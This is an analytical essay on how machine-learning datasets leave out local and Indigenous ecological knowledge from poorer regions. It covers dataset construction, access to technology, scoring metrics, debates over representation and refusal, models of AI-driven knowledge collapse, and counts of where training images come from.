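# Whose Knowledge Machine-Learning Datasets Capture: Local Ecological Knowledge and the North-South Divide in Data Collection

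## Local ecological knowledge and how a dataset is made

Most systems that recognise objects in photographs, or map crops and forests from satellite images, learn from examples that people have already labelled with the right answer. Researchers and companies in richer regions (the "global north", a rough shorthand that hides large differences) design and pay for most datasets of such examples. Much of what farmers, herders, foragers and Indigenous communities in poorer regions (the "global south") know about plants, land and water never gets into these datasets.

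A dataset can include a plant without recording what local people know about it. *Return to Bali* (Böhlen and Sujarwo, 2020) lists how people in Bali use the sugar palm (*Arenga pinnata*), one of the most useful trees there. They make cigarette paper and salad from the young leaves. They tap the male flower clusters for a sap that they drink fresh or turn into wine and vinegar, and bees make honey from the flowers. They build with the stem and eat the inner stem as a staple food. They boil and eat the fruit, twist fibres from the leaf sheaths into rope, brooms and roofing, and brew the roots as a remedy for urinary stones. A plant's uses also depend on its age. The shoots of one local bamboo are a vegetable and its grown stems are timber, while a papaya is a vegetable when young and a fruit when ripe. Böhlen, an artist who works with computing, and Sujarwo, an ethnobiologist, made an image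 dataset with Balinese farmers in which every picture of the palm has a single label, "sugar palm". They say that the dataset oversimplifies.

### Local, traditional and Indigenous knowledge

Local ecological knowledge, or local knowledge for short, is what people know about the plants, animals, land and water around them from living and working there. Traditional knowledge is what a community has passed down over generations. Indigenous knowledge is what Indigenous peoples know, whether old or new. In most villages the three overlap so much that nobody separates them, but some knowledge fits only one or two of these categories. For *New migration and distribution patterns of Atlantic walruses*, Martinez-Levasseur, Furgal and colleagues (2021) interviewed 33 hunters and elders from four Inuit communities in Arctic Quebec. The participants reported things they had seen themselves, as far back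 as the 1940s, and things they had learned from their ancestors. One of the 33 was not Inuk, but the local hunters' association regarded that hunter as a walrus expert. That hunter's knowledge is local but not Indigenous. An Inuk hunter's observation from the 2000s is both local and Indigenous, but not yet traditional.

Studies use the terms for local ecological knowledge inconsistently. *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* (2018) treats "local", "Indigenous" and "traditional" ecological knowledge as alternative names. One definition quoted in *A comparison of traditional plant knowledge between students and herders* makes traditional knowledge a subset of Indigenous knowledge, which would exclude a farming village with old customs but no Indigenous status. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, groups all of these under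 *indigenous and local knowledge*. Hernández-Vélez, Jackson and Krause (2026) adopt the same broad term in *Indigenous and local knowledge inclusion in forest fauna research*, their review of 62 studies of tropical forest animals, because researchers can define such knowledge in diverse terms. Two studies that both report on "traditional knowledge" may have measured different things.

Ethnobotanists, who study how people know, name and use plants, have three standard ways of recording this knowledge. The simplest is the free list. For *Wild edible plant knowledge, distribution and transmission* (2015), a researcher asked 62 Achí Maya villagers in Guatemala, including children over seven, to name all the wild food plants they knew in the area. Together, such lists give a fair idea of which plants are common knowledge and which only a few people can name. They contain little about how to use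 the plants, and the answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Using Ellenberg-Pignatti values to estimate habitat preferences* (2017), interviewers in Croatia asked separately about edible greens, fruits and medicines to help people remember.

*Ethnobotanical study of wild edible plants among Oromo communities in Aseko District* (2026) draws on 136 semi-structured interviews in Ethiopia, which covered set topics but left room for other subjects and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Fieldworkers asked for local names, edible parts, preparation, seasons and safety. They had longer conversations, over several visits, with 35 key informants about how people there classify plants and make poisonous ones safe. They also went on 42 guided field walks. On such a walk, informants and researchers look at the living plant together, record its GPS position and take a voucher specimen, a preserved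 sample that lets a botanist confirm the species. The walk links a local name to a species and a location, which makes it the closest thing in ethnobotany to producing a labelled training example, though the researcher's notebook contains far more than a label would.

### The steps, and what falls out at each

Whoever has the money usually chooses the question a dataset will answer. Fernández-Llamazares, Teixidor-Toneu and colleagues (2024), in *The global relevance of locally grounded ethnobiology*, observe that scientists in the global north can often finance large projects, and so end up coordinating them and controlling the decisions. For plants, the question has nearly always been which species a picture shows. Böhlen and Sujarwo (2020), in *Machine Learning in Ethnobotany*, reviewed a range of automatic identification systems for plants, insects, fish and plankton, built by scientists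 for scientists, and found none that combined species with use. A project designed to identify species has excluded what a plant is good for, and when, before anyone takes a photograph.

The next step is to choose the category list, the full set of names that the model may give as an answer. ImageNet, long a standard training set, contains more than 14 million web images and has over 20,000 categories, taken from a variant of WordNet, a database of English words. COCO, another popular collection, has 80. If an ordinary classifier is shown a plant whose name is not on its list, it can only return some other name, often with confidence. Local names may also divide things differently, for instance by splitting one species according to its age. Borrowing categories from ethnobiology would not automatically solve this, because, as Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues point out, studies that compare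 many sites have also relied mostly on the categories of western science. Even careful fieldwork can start in an outside language. *Ethnobotany of an indigenous tree Piliostigma thonningii* (2021) used questionnaires that were written in English and then translated into Benna and Hamer, the languages of the Ethiopians who answered them.

The makers then choose places and dates. If they collect images from the web, they get the places that people with cameras and fast connections photograph. If they go into the field, they can miss the relevant season. Mangoes ripen in Bali from November to January, but Böhlen and Sujarwo filmed in February and March. Local people's own records have similar gaps. Martinez-Levasseur and colleagues warn that walruses can seem concentrated along the coast on hunters' maps because the hunters themselves are concentrated there. They therefore had participants draw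 the limits of the area they knew, separately for each season and period. These boundaries let a reader distinguish areas with no walruses from areas where nobody looked, a distinction that readers can't make with an image collection that lacks them.

Capturing, the step at which someone presses the button, records how a thing looks but not its taste, its smell or the order in which people work with it. Framing the shot leaves out even more. Many species grow together in a Balinese forest garden, but Böhlen and Sujarwo filmed plants one at a time to keep classification manageable, and they concede that this captures less of the forest's complexity. Made Darmaja, a gardener they interviewed, knows a good deal about how the plants, insects and animals on one plot depend on each other, but a close-up of a durian doesn't show those relationships.

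People often label images far from where they were taken. Of six well-known image sets that Böhlen and Sujarwo compare, four got at least some of their labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. This is cheap, but Böhlen and Sujarwo caution that information is lost when the person who took the picture and the person who labels it come from different cultures. A worker on another continent can see a palm but has no way of knowing that it is a sugar palm due for tapping, and no field in which to record it.

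Cleaning removes blurred images, duplicates and labels on which the labellers disagree. An unusual but correct answer looks like a mistake at this stage, so it matters who decides what to remove. Martinez-Levasseur and colleagues also removed records, mostly isolated sightings, but they did so after taking the maps back to the communities, where participants told them which sightings were errors. An automatic filter for isolated points might have removed some of the same records, but it could not have distinguished errors from rare, correct sightings.

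The makers then split what remains into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they use to check it. Both sets normally come from the same collection and so have the same gaps. If the training set has no data from the dry season, the test set probably has none either, and the test won't show how the model performs then. When images are cut from video, neighbouring frames of one clip can end up in both sets, so the model is tested on images almost identical to those it learned from.

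The last step is scoring, which compares the model's answers with reference answers, or ground truth, that people have often checked in the field. Knowledge that has no reference answer adds nothing to the score, so a developer who tunes a model to raise its score has no reason to look for it.

### Absent places, absent categories, absent uses

These losses amount to three different failures, and mixing them up leads people to the wrong repair.

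A dataset can leave out a place. A plant classifier trained on pictures from European gardens but none from Balinese ones may misidentify a species in Bali that it was trained on, because the light and the surrounding plants are different. This is the easiest failure to find and fix, since researchers can take pictures in Bali, test the model on them, and then add them to the training data.

A dataset can lack a category for something that appears in its images. Suppose a land-cover map allows "forest" and "cropland" but has no category for agroforestry, the growing of trees, crops and sometimes animals together on one plot. Every agroforestry plot must then be classed as forest or cropland. More images of Bali will not help until somebody adds the category and relabels the images. An ordinary test will not reveal the problem either, because its reference answers use the same categories,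 so "forest" counts as correct.

The sugar palm illustrates the remaining failure. The data includes the place and the category, and a model could name every picture of the tree correctly, yet the data could still contain nothing about making rope or vinegar from it. Improving accuracy would not fix this. Böhlen and Sujarwo suggest multi-label classification, which attaches several descriptors to one image and could plausibly handle "fibre for rope" or "ready to tap". It would handle meaning less well. Böhlen and Sujarwo leave open how to include a plant's role in ritual, or the importance of a tree that one family has owned for generations.

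### The technology gradient

Villagers could in principle do much of this work themselves. Apart from who sets the question, the obstacle is the technology gradient, which is the difference in equipment, connectivity, computing power, money and expertise between where people design a dataset and where people collect it.

Böhlen and Sujarwo built their method around mobile phones because they are everywhere in emerging economies, which is truer of Indonesia than of the poorest countries. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with more than 95 per cent in high-income countries, and the gap in connectivity is wider (ITU, 2026).

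| ITU estimates for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

High-definition phone video takes up very roughly 100 megabytes a minute, so 3.4 gigabytes, a month's average use, would carry a little over half an hour of footage and nothing else. Data is also expensive in the least developed countries, where the median mobile package costs 6.1 per cent of average income per head, three times the usual affordability target of 2 per cent. The people who know the most about plants also tend to live in rural areas, where the signal is worst. Worldwide, 63 per cent of rural people are online, compared with 82 per cent of city dwellers.

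Images from the public Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but the pixels in their sharpest colour bands are 30 and 10 metres across respectively, so a single pixel can cover several trees. Images detailed enough to show single tree crowns mostly come from commercial operators, who charge by area. A well-funded mapping group can afford them more easily than a village cooperative can.

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of all. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, puts 77 per cent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity (centres that rent space to many customers) in high-income countries and less than 0.1 per cent in low-income ones. The Bank calls its figures indicative because companies guard the details, but other counts are similarly uneven. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) gives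 Africa 0.6 per cent of global data-centre capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025. Anyone with an internet connection and a credit card can rent computing power from abroad, but so far the poorest countries hardly do. The World Bank estimates that their share of American cloud exports in 2023 rounded to zero.

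Böhlen and Sujarwo needed only computers with a single graphics processor to train a plant classifier. But four of their five networks did better when they started from a version already trained on ImageNet. The two researchers would like to remove this dependency because of the bias in how ImageNet's makers chose its images. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks, create the same dependency on a much larger scale. A village project has the resources to adapt such a model, but it inherits whatever the original training left out.

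In a Brazilian village surveyed for *Evaluating different methods used in ethnobotanical and ecological studies* (2014), more than half of the people interviewed said they could not read or write, so a tool that takes only typed text would shut out many of those who know the plants. Speech is an alternative, but in 2020 Böhlen and Sujarwo could not use their own open-source transcription software on an interview in Indonesian, the national language of one of the world's most populous countries, because they had no adequate collection of recorded Indonesian to support it. They used a commercial service instead, which made many mistakes. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since, above all for languages much larger than Benna or Hamer.

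### What the scores measure

Research on these datasets often uses two kinds of score. For image classifiers, the usual one is top-1 error, the share of examples for which the model's first guess is wrong. Top-3 error is the share for which the right name is not among the model's three best guesses. Both are averages, so they do not show whether a model is nearly perfect on vanilla but very poor on mango.

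Maps need something else, because what they look for is often rare. Suppose an area contains 100 pixels of agroforestry. A model marks 80 pixels as agroforestry, and 60 of those are right. Precision is the share of its marks that are correct, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the real cases that it found, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

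F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Plain accuracy would make this model look much better than it is. If the map has 10,000 pixels, the model's 60 mistakes (20 false marks and 40 misses) still leave it 99.4 per cent accurate. A model that never marked any agroforestry would be 99.0 per cent accurate.

All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the ground truth. Suppose the surveyors who prepared the reference answers mistook some tended plots for wild forest. Nobody asked the farmers, who would have pointed out 50 more pixels of agroforestry, including all 20 of the model's supposedly false marks. With those pixels added to the reference answers, all 80 of the model's marks are correct and precision rises to 1.0, while recall drops to 80 out of 150, or 0.53. The F1 score rises only from 0.67 to 0.70, even though the original reference answers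 missed a third of the agroforestry in the area.

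## Arguments about what is lost and whether it matters

A map that misses a third of the agroforestry is a bad map, but the farmers aren't necessarily worse off because of it. Some people who have thought about this would collect as much local knowledge as they can, while others would rather keep it out of datasets altogether. Five arguments make up most of the debate.

### Absence as a harm

In Europe and North America, critics of AI mostly worry about what companies and governments do with data about people. Böhlen and Sujarwo think emerging economies worry instead about having no data at all. They write that what is not represented "can have no defensible rights in the knowledge society of the 21st century". Their premise seems to be that research, trade and government increasingly rely on digital records and on models trained on them. People whose plants and practices appear in neither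 have no record to cite when others make decisions about them.

This is too strong as a statement about law. A Balinese family that has held a forest plot for seven generations has whatever rights Indonesian law and village custom give it, and a collection of labelled plant pictures doesn't add to them. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that officials who plan from data will not make room for a practice missing from that data. Even then, representation has to benefit someone. Böhlen and Sujarwo admit that their own system fell short of their intentions and that they still need better ways to return its output to the public.

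Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, worries more about the knowledge itself. His Aeon essay *Holes in the web* (2025) points out that much of what people know exists only in speech and practice, often in a single language. It cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, which found that more than 75 per cent of 12,495 plant uses were unique to one local language. People increasingly read one AI answer where they used to compare several websites. The AI learned from the web and tends to repeat the most common answers there. Its output goes back onto the web, where the next model learns from it. Knowledge that was already rare online therefore becomes rarer, and users have less and less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

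Dennison illustrates the middle step with food. Suppose the favourite food is pizza in 60 per cent of the training texts, pasta in 30 per cent and biryani in 10 per cent. A model asked 100 times will tend to answer pizza more than 60 times and may never answer biryani. Dennison attributes this skew to training on next-word prediction. That isn't quite right, since such training rewards a model for matching the proportions, but biryani is underrepresented whatever the cause. Most of the skew comes from settings that make a model pick likelier words, and from later tuning towards answers that human raters prefer.

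Local knowledge was disappearing long before chatbots, and Dennison concedes that AI is not the root cause. But Dennison uses two cases to dispute the view that this is only a data problem, which more varied sources would fix. A chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa draws mostly on government advisories and development organisations, which rely on research literature. One of its senior leaders told Dennison that it leaves out local practices that might work, because the organisation can defend relying on published research if something goes wrong. In India, the non-profit SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local farming and herding practices. Funders question their scientific legitimacy, universities see no incentive to test them, and SEVA cannot afford the tests.

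Each case rests on a conversation with one person, but together they show a bottleneck that more fieldwork won't remove, because somebody still has to decide that a practice is reliable enough to pass on. There is also some reason for the chatbot's caution. Dennison's father put off surgery for a tumour on the tongue and took a traditional herbal oil instead. The tumour went away, but Dennison still doubts that the oil was the cause.

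If Dennison is right, plant knowledge should decline faster after people start using chatbots, and the knowledge that the web does not cover should decline fastest. A decline that began decades ago and continues at the same rate would suggest other causes.

### Models that bring their setting with them

Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, doubt that fuller datasets would be enough. A model built for one place carries assumptions about who keeps records, how reliable the power is and what happens after a mistake. India's food-ration system, for instance, relies on fingerprint checks, which fail most often for women, old people and manual labourers. Age and physical work wear fingerprints down, and poor rural connections cause further failures. More fingerprints in the training data would not help people whose own have worn down.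 A land-cover map with no category for agroforestry has a similar fault on a smaller scale.

When a company exports a model, it also exports these assumptions, often without the regulators, complaint channels and professional bodies that could force a correction at home. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues cite a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI, which found that 84 per cent dealt with planning and 24 per cent with continuous improvement, but none discussed when or how to retire a tool.

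The best evidence against the article's argument is work it cites on diagnostic models shared between rich and poorer countries, in which correcting for bias made the models fairer without making them less sensitive. So technical fixes can work, but the article argues that they have to be redone in each new place. In one test at a Colombian skin clinic, gaps between groups of patients that had been fairly small in the original setting became much larger. This is persuasive for medicine, where most of the article's evidence comes from, but only an analogy for plants and land.

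Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) make a related case about pictures in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*. They used the image generator DALL-E 3 to try to reproduce paintings by SM Sultan, a Bangladeshi artist who painted rural working people. DALL-E 3 badly misrepresented everyday things such as the *boti* (a kitchen blade fixed to a stand) and the *gamcha* (a thin cotton towel), and lost most of the local style. Longer prompts, prompts in local languages and help from ChatGPT did not produce what they wanted. They urge developers to stop treating larger datasets and more powerful models as the default response.

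Their experiment can't settle that, because a generator trained on thousands of captioned *botis* might well draw one correctly, and DALL-E 3 dates from 2023. But Safir and colleagues also object that communities in the global south have little say over how others collect, label and sell their images, and that objection would still apply if a generator drew a *boti* perfectly.

On this view, adding local examples should reduce mistakes about names and objects, but local people would still be unable to correct the tools and might not find them useful. The argument is much weaker if, after simply adding data, a model performs as well abroad as at home and the people using it are satisfied.

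### Knowledge that works in place

For centuries the Neeruganti community managed water in the chain of lakes that supplied Bengaluru, in southern India. As Dennison describes it, they controlled the flow, told farmers which crops suited that year's rain, dug silt out of the tanks and cleared the channels. When the authorities turned to distant dams and boreholes, the Neerugantis lost their role and many left for other work. People restoring the lakes now ask the elders for advice. A full transcript of what a Neeruganti knew would help the restoration, but it would not replace someone who watches the water every day and has the authority to redirect it.

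The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy did fieldwork with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon, at a time when Canadian wildlife managers were trying to "integrate" traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) with science. In *The Politics of TEK* (1999), he observed that the managers could use only what fitted their existing forms, such as numbers and lines on maps. They set aside the stories, values and social relations that made those facts meaningful to the people who supplied them. Nadasdy argued that the managers gained more data this way and kept the power to decide.

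Arun Agrawal, a political scientist, applied a similar criticism to databases in *Indigenous knowledge and the politics of classification* (2002). A compiler picks out the part of a practice that looks useful, tests it by scientific standards, and files it in a general form for anyone to use anywhere, discarding context at each step. Agrawal's earlier *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995) had pointed out that people who praised Indigenous knowledge for being local and always changing also proposed to save it in central archives, where it would no longer be local or change.

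One objection is that some knowledge is useful even to strangers, such as a warning that a root is poisonous. Another is that a poor record is better than none. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives natural building methods in India, told Dennison about missing the chance to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died. Agrawal's reply would be that money and decision-making power should go first to the people who hold the knowledge. The 1995 article calls for greater autonomy for Indigenous peoples so that they can keep using and changing what they know, a goal that doesn't rule out making records.

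Agrawal also doubts that a sharp line separates Indigenous from scientific knowledge. Each label covers very different kinds of knowledge, the two have borrowed from each other for centuries, and science, too, comes from particular settings. This weakens any claim that local knowledge is, unlike science, inherently impossible to record, and it weakens the idea that science works everywhere. Dennison gives the example of glass office towers, which overheat in the tropics because architects designed them for cool, dim climates.

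If knowledge depends on use, a village should lose it when the work that needs it stops, even if someone has documented it well. Where people keep their land and their work, the knowledge should survive without a database. The argument would be much weaker if people who learned from an app did as well in the field as people who learned by doing.

### Scale, transfer and retrieval

Many AI researchers would expect the gap to shrink without a special effort. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over 70 years, he argued, researchers in areas such as chess, speech and vision built human expertise into their systems by hand, and these systems were repeatedly outperformed by general methods that used more computing power. On this reasoning, a hand-made collection of Balinese plants may help for a few years, but a large model trained on nearly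 everything will then overtake it.

Scale alone can't supply facts about a language with almost no text, but a model that has learned hundreds of languages can transfer what it learned and needs little text in the next one. Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model (2024) describes a test on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Given a grammar, a word list and some example sentences, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

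A model that can look up documents while it answers can use a rare fact that exists in only one searchable place. Although *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* is mainly a warning, Peterson (2024) thinks that well-designed retrieval from original texts could preserve rare knowledge. Peterson also suggests that companies with customers worldwide may have a commercial reason to seek out languages with little data. Speech recognition on phones could also let people who do not write record what they know in their own language.

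The Kalamang result also shows the limit of this approach, because it depended on a linguist who had gone to the village and written the grammar. Retrieval has the same limit, since a search cannot find what nobody has recorded, and the farmers' chatbot shows that people may leave out even material they have. The web may also become a worse place to search. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds that a system's responses collapse when the documents it retrieves are its own earlier answers. Filtering out machine-written pages would not fully prevent this, because a person who asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes an article from it unaided still puts the model's answer online.

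Someone who trusts in scale can reply that recording is cheaper than ever and will get cheaper still. That is plausible for names and uses, but less so for skills. Of the five arguments, this one leads to the clearest prediction: each generation of general models should do better on local knowledge, and the gap between regions should narrow, without projects that collect data for the purpose. If models improve only on topics that someone has already written up, that would confirm half of the prediction.

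### The case for staying out

All four arguments so far assume that recording more of local people's knowledge would benefit them, or at least not harm them. The Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith had reason to doubt this. *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999) describes how outsiders took knowledge, images and objects from Indigenous peoples and claimed ownership of them, while rejecting the people who had made them. Given that history, a new request for data looks like another attempt to take what belongs to them. A community that refuses can still release its knowledge later, but it can't withdraw a copy that is already public.

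Böhlen and Sujarwo worry about what is missing from datasets, but they also supply some of the best evidence that being represented carries risks. The 1932 film *Virgins of Bali* showed bare-breasted Balinese women at a time when Hollywood banned the nudity of white women, and it helped turn the island into a tourist destination. Bali was widely represented, but the Balinese did not control how. Böhlen and Sujarwo also point out that phones can attach a location to every picture, and warn that others could misuse this information. A picture of a valuable wild plant, tagged with its location, shows people where to find the plant.

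Withholding data also has drawbacks. If an insurer or a ministry relies on a model, a community will be subject to it even if it withheld its data. Elders may also die before a safe archive exists, and their unrecorded knowledge may be lost. One reply is that a community can record its knowledge without publishing it and decide who hears the recordings, though this depends on workable consent rules. A community can also withhold only some of its knowledge, since sharing the name of a vegetable and sharing the recipe for a medicine carry different risks.

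If this argument is sound, we would expect communities with real control over their knowledge to share it selectively, and outsiders to make most of the money from knowledge that is published openly. The fear behind the argument is too general if communities with that control choose to publish nearly everything and benefit from it.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Dennison fears that rare knowledge will fade. Peterson built a mathematical simulation of a similar problem to study when people who are free to look for rare knowledge would make the effort.

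The truth in the simulation is a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick ends, or tails (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom). The middle represents common ideas and the tails represent rare ones. Nobody sees the whole curve. In each round, 25 people choose among three options:

- pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve, as a person does who works through an archive;
- pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from the middle;
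- do nothing.

In the default version, the AI source cuts off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, leaving a bit over half the curve. The public's picture of the truth is a smoothed curve drawn through the 100 most recent samples, all weighted equally regardless of source.

People get a reward when their sample moves the public picture closer to the truth. Some value this reward more than others, so they respond differently to a price cut. They can't know in advance what a sample will be worth, so they judge each source by the rewards it gave in earlier rounds and gradually revise their estimates. The system can therefore correct itself, because samples from the tails earn more as the tails go missing, and people who notice should return to the full source.

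A discount on the AI source works against that. Some people who found the archive only just worth the price now switch to the cheaper source. They bear only their own costs and rewards, but their switch adds to the crowding in the middle, which distorts the public picture for everyone. A new generation then arrives, every ten rounds in the default version. Newcomers assume the existing public picture is the whole truth and search only within its limits, so they don't know to look for what the previous generation neglected. The AI's cut-off also moves inward as a result.

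Peterson measures the gap between the public picture and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The results after nine generations are easier to read when compared with a picture that is missing the outer part of the curve but otherwise has exactly the right proportions. If a share *s* of the curve is missing, the distance is √(1 − √(1 − *s*)), so each result can be converted to the missing share that would give the same distance.

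| Price of the AI source | Distance from the truth | Share of the curve that would have to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the full source | 0.09 | about 2% |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | about 9% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | about 29% |

According to a much-quoted finding, a 20 per cent discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. That figure is the ratio of two distances, 0.22 and 0.09, calculated before rounding. It does not mean that people forget 2.3 times as much; by the comparison in the table, the missing share grows roughly sixfold. Peterson also gives a ratio of 3.2 for the 50 per cent discount, which does not fit the reported distances, since 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

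The result depends heavily on the settings. If the AI source cuts off only what is more than two standard deviations from the mean, the damage is minimal. If people quickly update their estimates of each source's value, they offset much of the discount's effect. Without generational change, the tails get thinner but the loss does not build up over time, so there is no collapse in the usual sense.

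Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and says that the "generations" could also be AI systems feeding on one another's output. The model assumes that AI output is narrow, and tests of the diversity of AI answers give this some support. For local ecological knowledge, a more important assumption is that the full source always remains available and equally easy to consult. The artisan who made the limestone brick will not always be there to ask. The model is too optimistic about local knowledge in that respect, but too pessimistic if a chatbot gives villagers access to information that no archive within reach ever offered them.

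### The MIT model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) raise a similar worry in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, but they attribute the problem to AI's accuracy rather than its narrowness. Their AI gives each person accurate advice about that person's own situation.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone in a community shares, and knowledge of one's own case. Effort produces both. A farmer who watches one field through a dry year learns about that field and a little about drought, and the neighbours pick up what the farmer learns about drought. (The farmer is an illustration; the paper's own examples are investors, doctors and programmers.) The farmer gains almost nothing from the neighbours' benefit, so does not consider it when deciding how closely to watch. Good AI advice about the field gives the farmer less reason to watch it, and the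 farmer then adds less to the community's general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes from one period to the next like this:

1 ÷ *X*(next) = 1 ÷ (*X* + new learning) + drift

New learning is people's effort multiplied by how much they learn per unit of effort and by the number of people who pool what they learn. Drift is the rate at which changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. The next stock of general knowledge is 1/(1/(current stock + new learning) + drift). If the stock and new learning are both 5 and drift is 0.1, the stock stays at 5, because 1/(1/10 + 0.1) = 5. If AI advice halves new learning, the stock falls to 1/(1/7.5 + 0.1), or about 4.3. People then gain less from effort because they have less general knowledge to build on, so the next group makes less effort and the stock falls again.

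Whether the stock of general knowledge falls to zero depends on how readily people cut back their effort. In the model, the burden of effort rises as a power, α, of the effort made. If α is above 1.25, a community with almost no knowledge left starts to rebuild it. If α is below 1.25, that community loses the rest, and if the AI is accurate enough, so does any community, however much knowledge it started with. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension of the model and find that if AI adds some knowledge of its own, the stock can still shrink a great deal but does not reach zero.

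There is little evidence from outside the model. The critique cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whose work is quite different from farming. The remedies are also hard to imagine in practice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A less drastic option is to pool what people learn more effectively, which always helps in the model.

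Peterson's model predicts that rare knowledge will be lost while common knowledge survives. The MIT model predicts the loss of the shared stock of knowledge, with small communities more exposed because fewer people contribute to it. Local knowledge is vulnerable to both kinds of loss because it is rare on the web and shared within the village. But the MIT model also assumes that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge, which is doubtful in farming, since a farmer can follow correct advice to sow on Tuesday without knowing why it is correct.

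The MIT model also leaves out grandparents. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins notes that the people in the model are all alike, live for one period, and never overlap with the next generation. Robbins argues that including older people who teach would change the model's main results about stability. This matters more for knowledge about plants than about investments, because elders pass on much of what people know about plants. The model probably overstates the danger where grandparents still take children into the forest, and is closer to the truth where they have stopped.

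Another model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, is relevant to whether one large AI system could serve everyone. It compares local systems, which each learn from nearby people or a single topic, with one global system that learns from all of them. The local systems improved learning in every environment considered, and replacing them with the global one worsened learning on at least one topic. The theorem does not establish which topic, and a global system could still be better on most others.

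## Counts of where training data come from

Most of these arguments assume that training data come largely from rich countries. Since at least 2017, researchers have checked this by assigning each item in a well-known dataset to a country and counting the items for each country. Their counts mostly agree on the overall pattern, although some record the place a picture shows and others record who published the dataset.

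### ImageNet and Open Images in 2017

Developers without their own pictures often used ImageNet or Open Images, a similar collection of about 9 million web images. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) were able to guess the country of roughly 2 million Open Images pictures from clues such as the surrounding text. The United States accounted for over 32 per cent of those, and six countries in North America and Europe for 60 per cent. China had 1 per cent and India 2 per cent, although they were the world's two most populous countries. In ImageNet, where fewer pictures had usable clues, about 45 per cent came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India.

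Shankar and colleagues at Google then looked for effects on trained models. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community they belonged to. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to misclassify the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, and labelled others as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. When the researchers mapped which parts of each picture had most influenced the classification, the maps highlighted the face rather than the clothes in every case they examined. In a second test, with web photographs from several countries, a classifier trained on Open Images recognised American and Australian bridegrooms with consistently high confidence, but its confidence varied much more for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones.

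This evidence is suggestive, but nobody retrained the classifiers with more Indian or Ethiopian weddings to see whether the errors went away. The researchers also found their test pictures with web search and another image classifier, which may have filtered out the hardest cases. Later tests measure accuracy by region more thoroughly. People in Hyderabad struggled to find any local picture for labels such as "infielder", a position in baseball. Extra photographs can't fix labels that don't fit a place, just as they can't fix a land-cover map with no category for agroforestry.

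### Reading the place from the caption

Models that generate or describe pictures now learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, and hardly any of these come with a reliable record of where someone took them. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, therefore worked from the captions. They studied English captions in three widely used collections, Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M), for 20 common things:

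- *buildings and rooms:* house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop
- *landscapes:* mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley
- *other things:* car, road, jewellery, wedding dress, flag

The researchers deliberately left out broad categories such as food and festivals, which take different forms in different cultures. Their list also has no crops, trees or animals, so the study bears on local ecological knowledge only indirectly.

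For each of the 20 words, they took up to a million captions from each collection. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place name. A program then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places, and the model used them to choose a country or answer that there was none. Finally, a separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing the word named, such as a portrait of a house's owners with a caption about the house.

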